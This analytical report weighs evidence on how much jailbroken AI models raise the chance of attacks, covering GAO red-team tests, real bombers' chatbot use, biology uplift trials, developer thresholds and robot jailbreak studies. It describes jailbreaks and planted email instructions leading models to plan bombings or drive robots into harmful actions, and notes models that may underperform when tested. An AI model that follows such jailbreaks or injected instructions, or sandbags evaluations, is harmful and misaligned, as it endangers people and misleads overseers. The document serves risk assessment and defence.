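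*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that none of the recent work it cites, including Brent and McKelvey's, demonstrates a complete weapon, but it expects AI and laboratory automation to keep eroding the physical and tacit-knowledge barriers. It therefore treats those barriers as a time-limited assumption that someone has to keep checking. An assessor who relies on a low probability for the formulation step should date that estimate.

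### Shorter chains

The dispute matters much less for conventional explosives. Building a bomb doesn't require growing or enhancing an organism, and people with modest resources have carried out many bombings. Fewer hard steps remain after planning, so help with planning can matter more.

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and bypassed the safeguards of all four. GAO published the results in November as *Artificial Intelligence*. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators used two of the chatbots to plan a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. They got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director,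 told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had reviewed the design for the bombing and confirmed that it would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*).

This is good evidence that a jailbreak in 2026 could get someone through the planning of a bombing. With a similar result for a biological weapon, most of the difficulty would remain. Even for explosives, the GAO's conclusion covered only the planning and not the physical work. As Walsh put it, the AI can't go to the store for you. The GAO called the plans largely viable but said that a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond the information supplied.

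The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports an objection from Anthropic, Claude's developer, that the tests may not show any advantage over ordinary internet searches. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Its results therefore show what a jailbroken chatbot can provide but do not measure uplift.

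### Attackers who used chatbots

On 1 January 2025 a US Army soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. Seven people had minor injuries, and the hotel was almost undamaged. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* adds that he had looked into how much explosive he would need. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said he knew of no earlier US case in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device (MPR News, 2025).

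The police described the questions the attacker had asked but did not show that the answers changed what he did or how well he did it, although McMahill called the use of AI a "game-changer". The attacker was a member of the Army's special forces, and he could have found at least some of the answers with a search engine. The police also did not say that he had needed a jailbreak. The last step in the chain, from an explosion to serious casualties, largely failed. The day after the explosion, McMahill said the man had probably planned a more damaging attack but the truck's steel sides had absorbed much of the force (Fortune, 2025).

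In May 2025 a man detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025) cites records from an AI chat application showing that he had researched how to make powerful explosions. It also alleges that an accomplice shipped him large quantities of an explosive precursor, stayed with him for two weeks that winter and joined him in "running experiments" in a garage. The bombing came more than three months later.

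The chatbot was part of this chain, but officials did not say it was decisive, and the dates suggest that the plot did not depend on it for materials. According to the federal complaint, as described in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025), the accomplice's purchases began in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chat records the Justice Department cites are from January 2025. By then the bomber had a supplier and would soon have a partner to experiment with, either of which may have helped him more than any text.

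McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports a finding that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. The finding comes from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies extremists' use of technology, so it is less authoritative than an official account of the evidence would be.

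*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also cites interviews in which Boko Haram militants said they used chatbots a lot, including to make their explosives more powerful. The militants' statements are more telling than the count because they describe a benefit, though nobody has tested whether the devices improved. The count is weak evidence of a benefit because it would rise as chatbots become an ordinary way to look things up, even if the answers never helped the plotters.

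### Time and points of detection

A long chain also exposes the attacker to other people for longer. If someone preparing an attack has a 5% chance of coming to the authorities' attention each month, the chance over a year is 46%, compared with about 0.2% for an attacker who needs only a day. The constant 5% rate is invented, and careful attackers will have a lower one, but the chance of being noticed still grows with time.

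Acquisition is an obvious step at which to check for attackers, because they usually have to deal with a supplier. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with lists of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Batalis describes three questions for checking customers: whether they are who they claim to be, have suitable credentials, and have a legitimate use for the product. Answering these questions takes money and time because suppliers have never heard of many research institutions and new companies. When Batalis wrote in December 2024, several companies screened orders voluntarily, and US rules required screening only for federally funded research.

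Purchase reporting plays a similar role for explosives. European Union law, for example, requires sellers of certain precursor chemicals to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. In either case, the supplier doesn't need to know whether a chatbot was involved, so these checks work equally well against attackers who never used one.

Checks can also help without catching anyone. Aum apparently feared that a purchase could be traced, so it turned to other sources and seems to have ended up with harmless material. In 1990 Japanese police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. The cult took the arrests to mean a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which seems to have set the biological programme back by more than a year.

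But an opportunity to detect an attack helps only if someone acts on it. When Aum sprayed its second agent from a rooftop in a residential area in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell and police took samples, but the police did not test them until after the subway attack two years later. In the Palm Springs case, the alleged purchases of precursor continued for more than two and a half years. An assessor should therefore base the probability of detection on how often such checks have stopped people, where that is known, rather than on how many checks exist.

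Chatbot records offer another chance to detect an attack, one that hardly existed before 2022. Batalis suggests that developers monitor use for worrying patterns. In the GAO's tests, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended and the investigators had what they needed. In Las Vegas and Palm Springs, the public learned of the attacker's conversations with a chatbot after the explosion.

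### The missing base rate

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives a probability for each stage of a cyberattack but not for the stages of a biological attack, because there has been no complete modern biological attack to learn from. Analysts can estimate how often cyberattackers get past a given stage and use breach reports to correct their estimates. For a biological attack, they have to estimate how likely a hypothetical novice who reached the formulation stage would be to complete it.

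The known cases are too few to narrow the range much. Bleek counts two known non-state efforts to make and spread biological weapons of the type Aum attempted. One was Aum's own, which killed no one, and the other was the letters posted to the US media and Congress in 2001, which killed five people. If success means causing a death, one of the two efforts succeeded, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 1% to 99%. If success means causing mass casualties, neither succeeded, and the interval is zero to 84%.

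The record may contain so few attacks because almost everyone who tries fails, or because almost nobody tries. The difference matters because a chatbot could affect the number of attempts and their success rate separately.

Expert estimates are the usual substitute for data, and biosecurity researchers have collected them for years. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that a usable exercise would have to give a separate probability for every stage in the chain, compare against an explicit baseline and use a method that different companies accept. No published exercise on biological attacks does all of this. Experts also disagree about the structure of the calculation, including how far an attacker can switch to another route when one fails at acquisition or delivery.

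After Aum's attacks, several senior American officials and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) examines these predictions roughly 25 years later, when no attack of the kind they described had taken place. This record also suggests that a confident expert figure for biological attacks should have a wide range around it, like the seventyfold range around Righetti's baseline. It doesn't show that the danger was small, since an event with a 30% chance usually doesn't happen.

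## Measuring how much a model's help changes those steps

A jailbroken answer helps an attacker with the later steps only if it is correct and the attacker can use it. Jailbreak experiments rarely test whether an answer is correct, and their design doesn't let them test whether anyone could use it. The evidence on use comes mostly from uplift trials, in which researchers give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do.

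### Whether the answer works

Many jailbreak benchmarks record a success when the model does not refuse and its answer looks like what the attacker asked for. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, requiring the answer to be relevant to the harmful request, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. Their software splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources, works out which steps depend on which, and scores from 0 to 1 how well someone could follow the whole answer. Any score above 0.25 counts as a success, which is a fairly low threshold because the scoring guide describes 0.25 as "minimally actionable".

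Wu and colleagues then took multi-step answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The software rejected 26 of 51 from one benchmark, 17 of 49 from another, 15 of 68 from a third and none of the 77 from the fourth. It rejected 24% overall, but the variation between benchmarks, from none to about half, matters more than the average. These rejections are only disagreements with the original labels, since nobody independently checked which answers were wrong.

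The software probably also lets through many useless answers. In a test on 154 deliberately false answers that models gave instead of refusing, it accepted 42% as successful jailbreaks, while five other evaluation methods accepted between 57% and 96%. A later check of the test material found that about 40% of the relevant answers lacked specific detail, and that some vague instructions had passed anyway. However, the software evaluates one answer at a time, while a real attacker can ask about whatever is missing.

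An assessor therefore needs to reduce an attack success rate to exclude useless answers before using it in the causal chain. If a jailbreak works in 80% of trials but half of the resulting answers are useless, the rate to use is 40%. The right reduction for weapons-related text is unknown because these benchmarks mix many kinds of harmful request. The jailbreak may also make the model less accurate. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy on harmless mathematics problems fell by up to 92% after a jailbreak. An assessor can be more confident when a specialist has examined the particular answer, as the bomb squad commander did in the GAO's test.

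### The main laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether models help novices do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks between June and August 2025. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the model group had something close to what a reliable jailbreak would provide.

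The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the laboratory work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a procedure, learn to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

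The main measure, which the researchers registered before the trial began, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the rates for the separate tasks in its summary.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
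| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant by the usual standard, though the one for growing cells comes close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that difference is significant, with 80% of those with models succeeding, compared with 63% of those without. Over the whole trial, the model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

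The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within a task come in sequence and a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. A statistical model that accounts for the order still gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

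### What the null result can exclude

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the main result. An assessor can still use the trial to rule some things out, but has to distinguish the absolute change from the ratio.

The observed difference is 1.4 percentage points in favour of the internet group. A standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points worse with models to about 7 points better. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% completion with models and 12% without, a gain of 15 points. The trial is good evidence against a gain that large. In Righetti's AI scenario, a model enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work. Judging by the trial, mid-2025 models probably did not help people like its participants that much, at least within eight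 weeks.

The ratio is much less certain. Hong and colleagues put the model group's completion rate at 0.79 times that of the internet group, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter and with models more than doubling it. The forecasters' predicted ratio, 2.25, is inside this interval, although their predicted gain in percentage points is outside the interval for that measure. The researchers calculated afterwards that, with completion this rare, they had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success but only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so they would probably have found no significant difference even if models had doubled the odds.

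Doubling the chance of success at one stage would also double the overall chance of an attack if the other stages stayed the same, so an assessor can't dismiss the increase even if it is only a few percentage points.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a model that allows for differences between participants and between tasks. They estimated that access to LLMs multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32 (95% range 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that the true effect is positive. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate is 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it uses results from the easier tasks to help estimate the effect on the harder ones. The estimate is a reasonable best guess, but it deserves less confidence than a result from the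 analysis they had registered.

Success at different steps was also correlated in these data. Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives a completion rate of about 2.0% for the model group and 1.2% for the internet group, but the actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. This was partly because people who did well at one task tended to do well at another, and partly because only those who had succeeded at growing cells could attempt virus production. An assessor who had only the separate rates would have greatly underestimated completion and wrongly concluded that the model group had the higher rate.

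The trial did not include acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory or turning anything into a weapon. Participants also did each task separately instead of carrying their own product from one to the next. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the same people could have completed the whole process alone.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, much smaller pilot that found a larger difference. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. None had laboratory experience. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its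 favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the completion rates do not measure what novices could do unaided.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail how people use the model and where they fail. Those records can help a developer find where to add safeguards, but an assessor estimating the probability of a step still needs the larger trial.

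### Why better answers may not mean better laboratory work

Novices do far better with models than without them when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding or design task each.

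The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, is a ratio of odds, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is between three and four times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory problems, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, and expert virologists scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their score may understate what they know. Some of the novices had experience testing and prompting models, which ordinary novices would lack.

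The experiment also provides some evidence on whether people need a jailbreak. About 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and they evidently got plenty of relevant help. The lack of complaints doesn't show how often the models would have refused an openly malicious request.

One reason so little of this advantage appeared in the laboratory is that a benchmark supplies the question. An expert has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and removed irrelevant details. A novice at the bench may not realise that anything has gone wrong, and so may never ask.

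Novices also have trouble recognising a wrong answer. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA assembly task. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. In computer-based tasks, Zhang and colleagues also found that when novices with models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. A wrong answer that would lose one mark in a benchmark can waste several days in the laboratory and ruin everything that depends on it.

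Some skills are easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the larger trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. While preparing the Los Alamos pilot, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, but it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have.

Tacit knowledge, however, explains less of the result than expected. Growing cells depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. The researchers therefore expected it to be hard for people without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. More than four-fifths of each group failed at DNA assembly, where exact information matters a great deal and the models kept getting it wrong. If inaccurate answers were an important obstacle, more accurate models could remove it without any improvement in people's manual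 skills, and the 2025 null result could quickly become outdated.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, thinks it may understate what models could do for people in the real world. In an essay for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, he notes that the results depended on both the models' abilities and how well novices used them, and many participants may have been slow to learn how. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a failed experiment. Righetti also says the trial points to a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. Participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, which is some evidence against the idea that more use would have helped.

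### Trials with experts

A more basic objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts that successful attackers in a long chain will mostly be highly capable. They can ask better questions and spot bad answers. An AI model that did nothing for a novice might save such attackers months, and a trial of undergraduates would miss that benefit.

The objection is sound for the most severe attacks, but the novice trials are still relevant. Novices are so numerous that even a small rise in their chances of success could matter if the hard steps became easier. Developers also name novices in their lower danger thresholds.

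Trials with experts have so far measured written plans. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports a series of trials by Anthropic in which participants wrote laboratory protocols with or without a model. Participants using Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 1.82 times as high as the comparison group. With Opus 4.5, released that November, the ratio was 1.97, just under the warning level of 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and participants using it made more critical errors.

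The samples were small and the published ratios have no confidence intervals, so the apparent trend in these figures, first upward and then flat, may not be real. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that a model might perform below its ability in such a trial. Other researchers cannot repeat the trials.

Even a precise ratio would be hard to use, because a protocol score doesn't measure the chance of success. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives the average number of critical failures in participants' protocols as 5.6 with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. None of the protocols was complete. If one critical failure is enough to ruin the work, someone who follows a protocol exactly will fail whether it has four or six. But an expert who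 can find and correct four mistakes, but not six, gains a great deal from the protocol with fewer. An assessor can't distinguish these cases from the score alone and would need a trial in which experts carried out their plans.

Such a trial would be difficult to run. Righetti points out that experts are harder to recruit than students, that success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure, and that work closer to real weapons needs stricter oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting designs now. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, which he considers affordable.

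### What developers report about their newest models

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can run a trial of this length, so they rely on benchmarks, expert judgment and short exercises. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as teams with expert support, cause far more damage than COVID-19 did.

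In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it had not reached CB-2. Anthropic called the CB-2 decision a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The statement about the model without safeguards is the relevant one for assessing jailbreaks.

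Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, dated 1 September, covers one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards for areas such as biology, while Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection. Anthropic again treats the model as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds, so its assessment focuses on whether the model could replace expert researchers or considerably speed up their work. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of that assessment, notes that the newest automated test for the higher threshold dates from May. It urges Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

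Safeguards can change what an attacker gets. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. The system passes requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful work, to another model, Opus 5. An answer about virology may therefore not have come from the most capable model, so an assessor has to establish which model a jailbreak reached.

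Other developers have reached similar positions on weaker evidence than their labels suggest. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats, but treated the model as if it could. It did the same for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, while describing the biological uplift as modest. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold for helping attackers with low to medium resources.

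These are decisions about precautions, made under uncertainty, and an assessor should not treat them as measurements of uplift. For example, Anthropic provisionally placed Opus 4 at CB-1 in May 2025. A month later, Opus 4 was among the models available in the novice trial, which found no significant gain in completing the core tasks. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic could not rule out significant help and the trial was too small to rule out a doubling.

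The newer statements still deserve weight, because every laboratory trial described here used models from 2025 or earlier, and the reported capabilities have since moved from helping novices towards helping experts. An assessor in late 2026 who applied the 2025 result unchanged would be assuming that a year of progress had made no difference.

### Machines that take over laboratory work

So far, the chain has included steps that a person must do by hand. Automation could let an attacker replace that manual skill with correct instructions, which a language model may be able to supply.

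A remote laboratory, or cloud laboratory, runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. Machines measure, mix and incubate the samples, and the customer receives the results as data. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs software with little supervision, could in principle draft the experiment, translate it into commands for the machines, read the results and revise the plan. The customer's manual skill would no longer matter. Success would depend on whether the instructions were right, and models are getting better at that much faster than people learn laboratory technique.

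Researchers have demonstrated several parts of this arrangement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes CRISPR-GPT, a system that plans gene-editing experiments and is meant to help non-experts. In the Virtual Lab project, AI agents designed 92 nanobodies (small proteins related to antibodies) against the virus that causes COVID-19, and laboratory tests then validated them. LabOS connects AI agents to smart glasses and robots so that the agents can assist with experiments in progress. Zhang and colleagues found one of their largest effects in a programming task, where novices scored 78% with models and 17% without.

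None of these projects shows that a novice could have run it alone. The designs came from research teams that had good laboratories and knew what a sensible result would look like. Hong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not hold for models connected to tools that automate laboratory work, because they tested no such models. The effect of automation on a novice's chance of completing the dangerous steps has therefore not been measured.

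Automation would also add a step, because a remote laboratory has an operator who decides which customers to accept and which experiments to run, and who keeps a record of both. An attacker using such a laboratory would need the operator's permission instead of laboratory skill, much as a customer needs a DNA supplier's approval. How much the attacker gains depends on how carefully the operator checks. An attacker who owned the machines would avoid that check but would need money, space and someone able to keep them working. Laboratory automation does little to help with delivery, which happens outside the laboratory.

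For these reasons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends watching the estimated probabilities for the physical stages and treating a sustained rise as a warning. Trials in which novices do everything by hand would be slow to show such a rise. A useful next trial would compare a group given a model and access to automated equipment with a group given only the equipment.

### Why a benchmark score is not a chance of attack

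The most serious mistake an assessor can make with this evidence is to read a benchmark score as the probability of an attack, or of a step in one. Mythos Preview correctly answered 57% of the difficult questions on the Virology Capabilities Test (*Section 2*), but this does not mean that a user has a 57% chance of doing the work. Virologists scored only 22% on the same test, and that clearly does not mean they fail at nearly four-fifths of their work.

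In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as Righetti recounts in his essay for METR. The 77 people in the laboratory trial's model group could use o3 from the first day, but only four of them completed the core tasks.

Taking only a ratio from the benchmark is less crude but still wrong. If an attacker had a 2% chance of completing the laboratory work without a model, applying the odds ratio of 4.16 from the computer-based study would raise that chance to about 8%. The laboratory trial's combined estimate, which ranges from 0.69 to 2.35, would put it between 1.4% and 4.7%. The laboratory range is the better starting point because it comes from people doing physical work. However, the 2% is invented, and the range describes novices using mid-2025 models in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

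Multiplying the ratio for a typical task across several tasks can also overstate how much a model helps. Cubing the typical ratio of 1.42 gives nearly a threefold increase in the chance of completing three tasks, but the estimated ratio for the three core tasks together is only 1.32. One likely reason is that the few people who finish all three tasks are the most able and have less to gain from help at each step. An assessor should therefore apply a ratio measured over a whole sequence only once, to that sequence, and estimate acquisition and delivery separately.

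## Measuring how often a harmful instruction becomes robot motion

Researchers can give a robot a harmful instruction and watch what it does, but nobody can safely run the later stages of a weapons attack to see how often they succeed. This makes the robot's causal chain much easier to measure, at least as far as the motion. That part of the chain has four steps: the attacker must reach the robot, the language model must accept the instruction, the model must produce a plan the robot can run, and the robot must complete the motion.

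Most experiments begin at the second step, and some also end there. Researchers tend to report an attack success rate in every case, so two studies with rates of 80% may have measured quite different things.

### Reaching the robot

Experimenters already have access to the robot, so their results can show what kind of access each attack needs, but not what share of would-be attackers would gain that access.

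Robey and colleagues tested three kinds of access. They had the complete driving model, which anyone can download, although downloading it doesn't give an attacker control of a car that uses it. For the Jackal, they knew the language model's built-in instructions and the design of the system around it. They could give the robot dog instructions only by speaking to it through the manufacturer's phone app. They had prepared many of their inputs on a computer beforehand, and an attacker who did the same might need only a few minutes with the robot.

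In *POEX*, a study of jailbreaks on robot arms and humanoid robots, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who can change what the robot hears but not the model itself. They developed their attack with full access to openly available models and report that it also works on models they could only query.

Some newer robots can be attacked by people who never speak to them. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested coding agents that control a robot arm and can also read email and files. In some tests the user was innocent, and a third party had planted an instruction in material the agent would read, such as an email or a software update. These attacks succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for physical machines, also describes an attack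 that uses deceptive text in the robot's surroundings.

Robey and colleagues gave the need for physical access as one reason for not expecting a catastrophe yet, but attackers no longer need it for robots like these. However, an attacker who works through an email can't easily tell when the robot will act or who will be nearby, which probably matters a good deal to someone who wants to hurt a particular person. The success rate also includes outcomes that injure nobody. In one test the agent changed a setting to reduce how far the arm could turn, and Sun and Zhang counted such attacks as successful once the agent had saved the change, without requiring the arm to move.

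An assessor therefore has to estimate this first step from how people use a particular robot. The estimate depends mostly on who can give the robot instructions and whether it reads text from outsiders.

### The Pennsylvania experiments

Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania gave each of their three systems seven harmful tasks and ran each form of attack five times per task, for a total of 35 trials per attack on each system.

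| System | What counted as success | Direct request | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a driving model | A written plan that would be dangerous if a car followed it | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot | The robot carried out planned actions that served the harmful task | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2, a robot dog | The robot physically completed the requested action | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

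Direct requests usually failed, but the strongest attack succeeded in every trial. In each of those trials, the attacker had up to ten rounds to improve the input, so the rate applies to a persistent attacker rather than a single prompt.

The three perfect scores don't mean the same thing, because only the two robots had to act. Even those robots could do much less than the name of a task suggested. For "bomb detonation", the dog walked forward a metre and sat down, with no bomb on its back. In its version, the Jackal looked for the most harmful place to set off a bomb, and in the example Robey and colleagues give, it chose a spot near a person at a desk.

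Of the seven tasks given to both robots, only colliding with a person and pushing shelves onto someone would injure people directly. Blocking an emergency exit hurts people only in an emergency, and finding possible weapons does so only if someone uses them. The other tasks included entering a forbidden area and secretly watching people. No trial measured injury, so the assessor has to estimate separately how often a completed motion hurts anyone.

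### What 35 successes out of 35 can support

An attack that succeeds in all 35 trials may still fail sometimes. If each trial is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of 35 successes in a row is p³⁵, which equals 5% when p is about 0.918. An attack with a lower success rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time, so the 95% lower bound on the true rate is about 92%.

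These trials were not independent, because each set of 35 consisted of seven tasks repeated five times. When the researchers made direct requests to the driving model, all five successes came from the same task, driving through a stop sign, and the other six tasks failed in all 30 trials. The four repeats of each task therefore added almost no information.

If the assessor counts each task once, the strongest attack has seven successes out of seven, and the lower bound falls to about 65%. For a claim about LLM-controlled robots in general, counting systems makes more sense, and three successes out of three systems give a lower bound of only 37%. Even that bound assumes the three systems are a random sample, but the researchers chose them to represent different levels of access.

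*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a benchmark of robot safety, handles repeated trials more carefully. Each model attempts each of eleven tasks ten times in every setting, but the repeats differ only in the model's random choices. Alt therefore calculates uncertainty from the variation between tasks, as if there were eleven observations instead of 110.

The Pennsylvania results are also two years old, but the attack still works fairly well. In a benchmark that Li and colleagues describe, it succeeded 81% of the time against Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a more recent Google model for robots, when there was no protective layer.

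### When the model accepts but the plan fails

Lu and colleagues found that jailbreaks developed for chatbots often produced harmful plans that looked convincing but did nothing when the robot ran them. Some plans used commands the robot didn't have, some had steps that made no logical sense, and others required movements the robot couldn't physically make.

Lu and colleagues designed their own attack to avoid these failures and tested it on three open models with 150 harmful instructions. On average the models accepted 70% of the instructions, and the execution success rate was 60%. If both figures are shares of all 150, about 86% of the accepted instructions ran successfully (0.60 ÷ 0.70).

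The gap is probably wider for attacks that nobody has adapted to robots. When Robey and colleagues tried an automated attack designed for chatbots on the Jackal, it succeeded in only 5 of 35 trials, while the version they adapted for robots succeeded in all 35. They attribute the lower rate to plans that misused the robot's commands.

Accepted plans may fail even more often without a jailbreak. Li and colleagues report results from SafeAgentBench, which gives AI agents hazardous tasks in a simulated home. One system, ProgPrompt, rejected 7% of the detailed hazardous tasks and reached the harmful end state in 51%. In the other 42%, it neither refused nor caused the harm. Counting every task it didn't refuse as harmful would give a rate of 93%, nearly twice the measured 51%.

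A count of refusals can also make a robot look safer than it is. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of security threats, notes that a model may refuse a command in words and still produce the harmful plan. If the software runs the plan and ignores the words, the refusal does not prevent harm.

The difference between approving a command and carrying it out matters when interpreting a widely reported study by King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved having a robot take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who depend on such aids compared this to breaking their leg. Several models also rated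 it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office staff with a kitchen knife.

The researchers asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate the tasks in text, as Li and colleagues point out, though the university's announcement concludes that robots using popular AI models are unsafe for general use. A rating of feasible may mean only that a robot could do the task. A model that approved only one harmful command in a hundred would also count as having approved at least one. The study is good evidence that these chatbots had serious gaps in their judgment, but it doesn't measure how often a robot would act on a harmful instruction.

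### Current models often accept without a jailbreak

More recent experiments put current models in control of robots, usually without any attempt to trick them. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave five harmful instructions to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for written instructions, but only 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot. Six of them also controlled a real two-armed robot, and they refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the position of its grippers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

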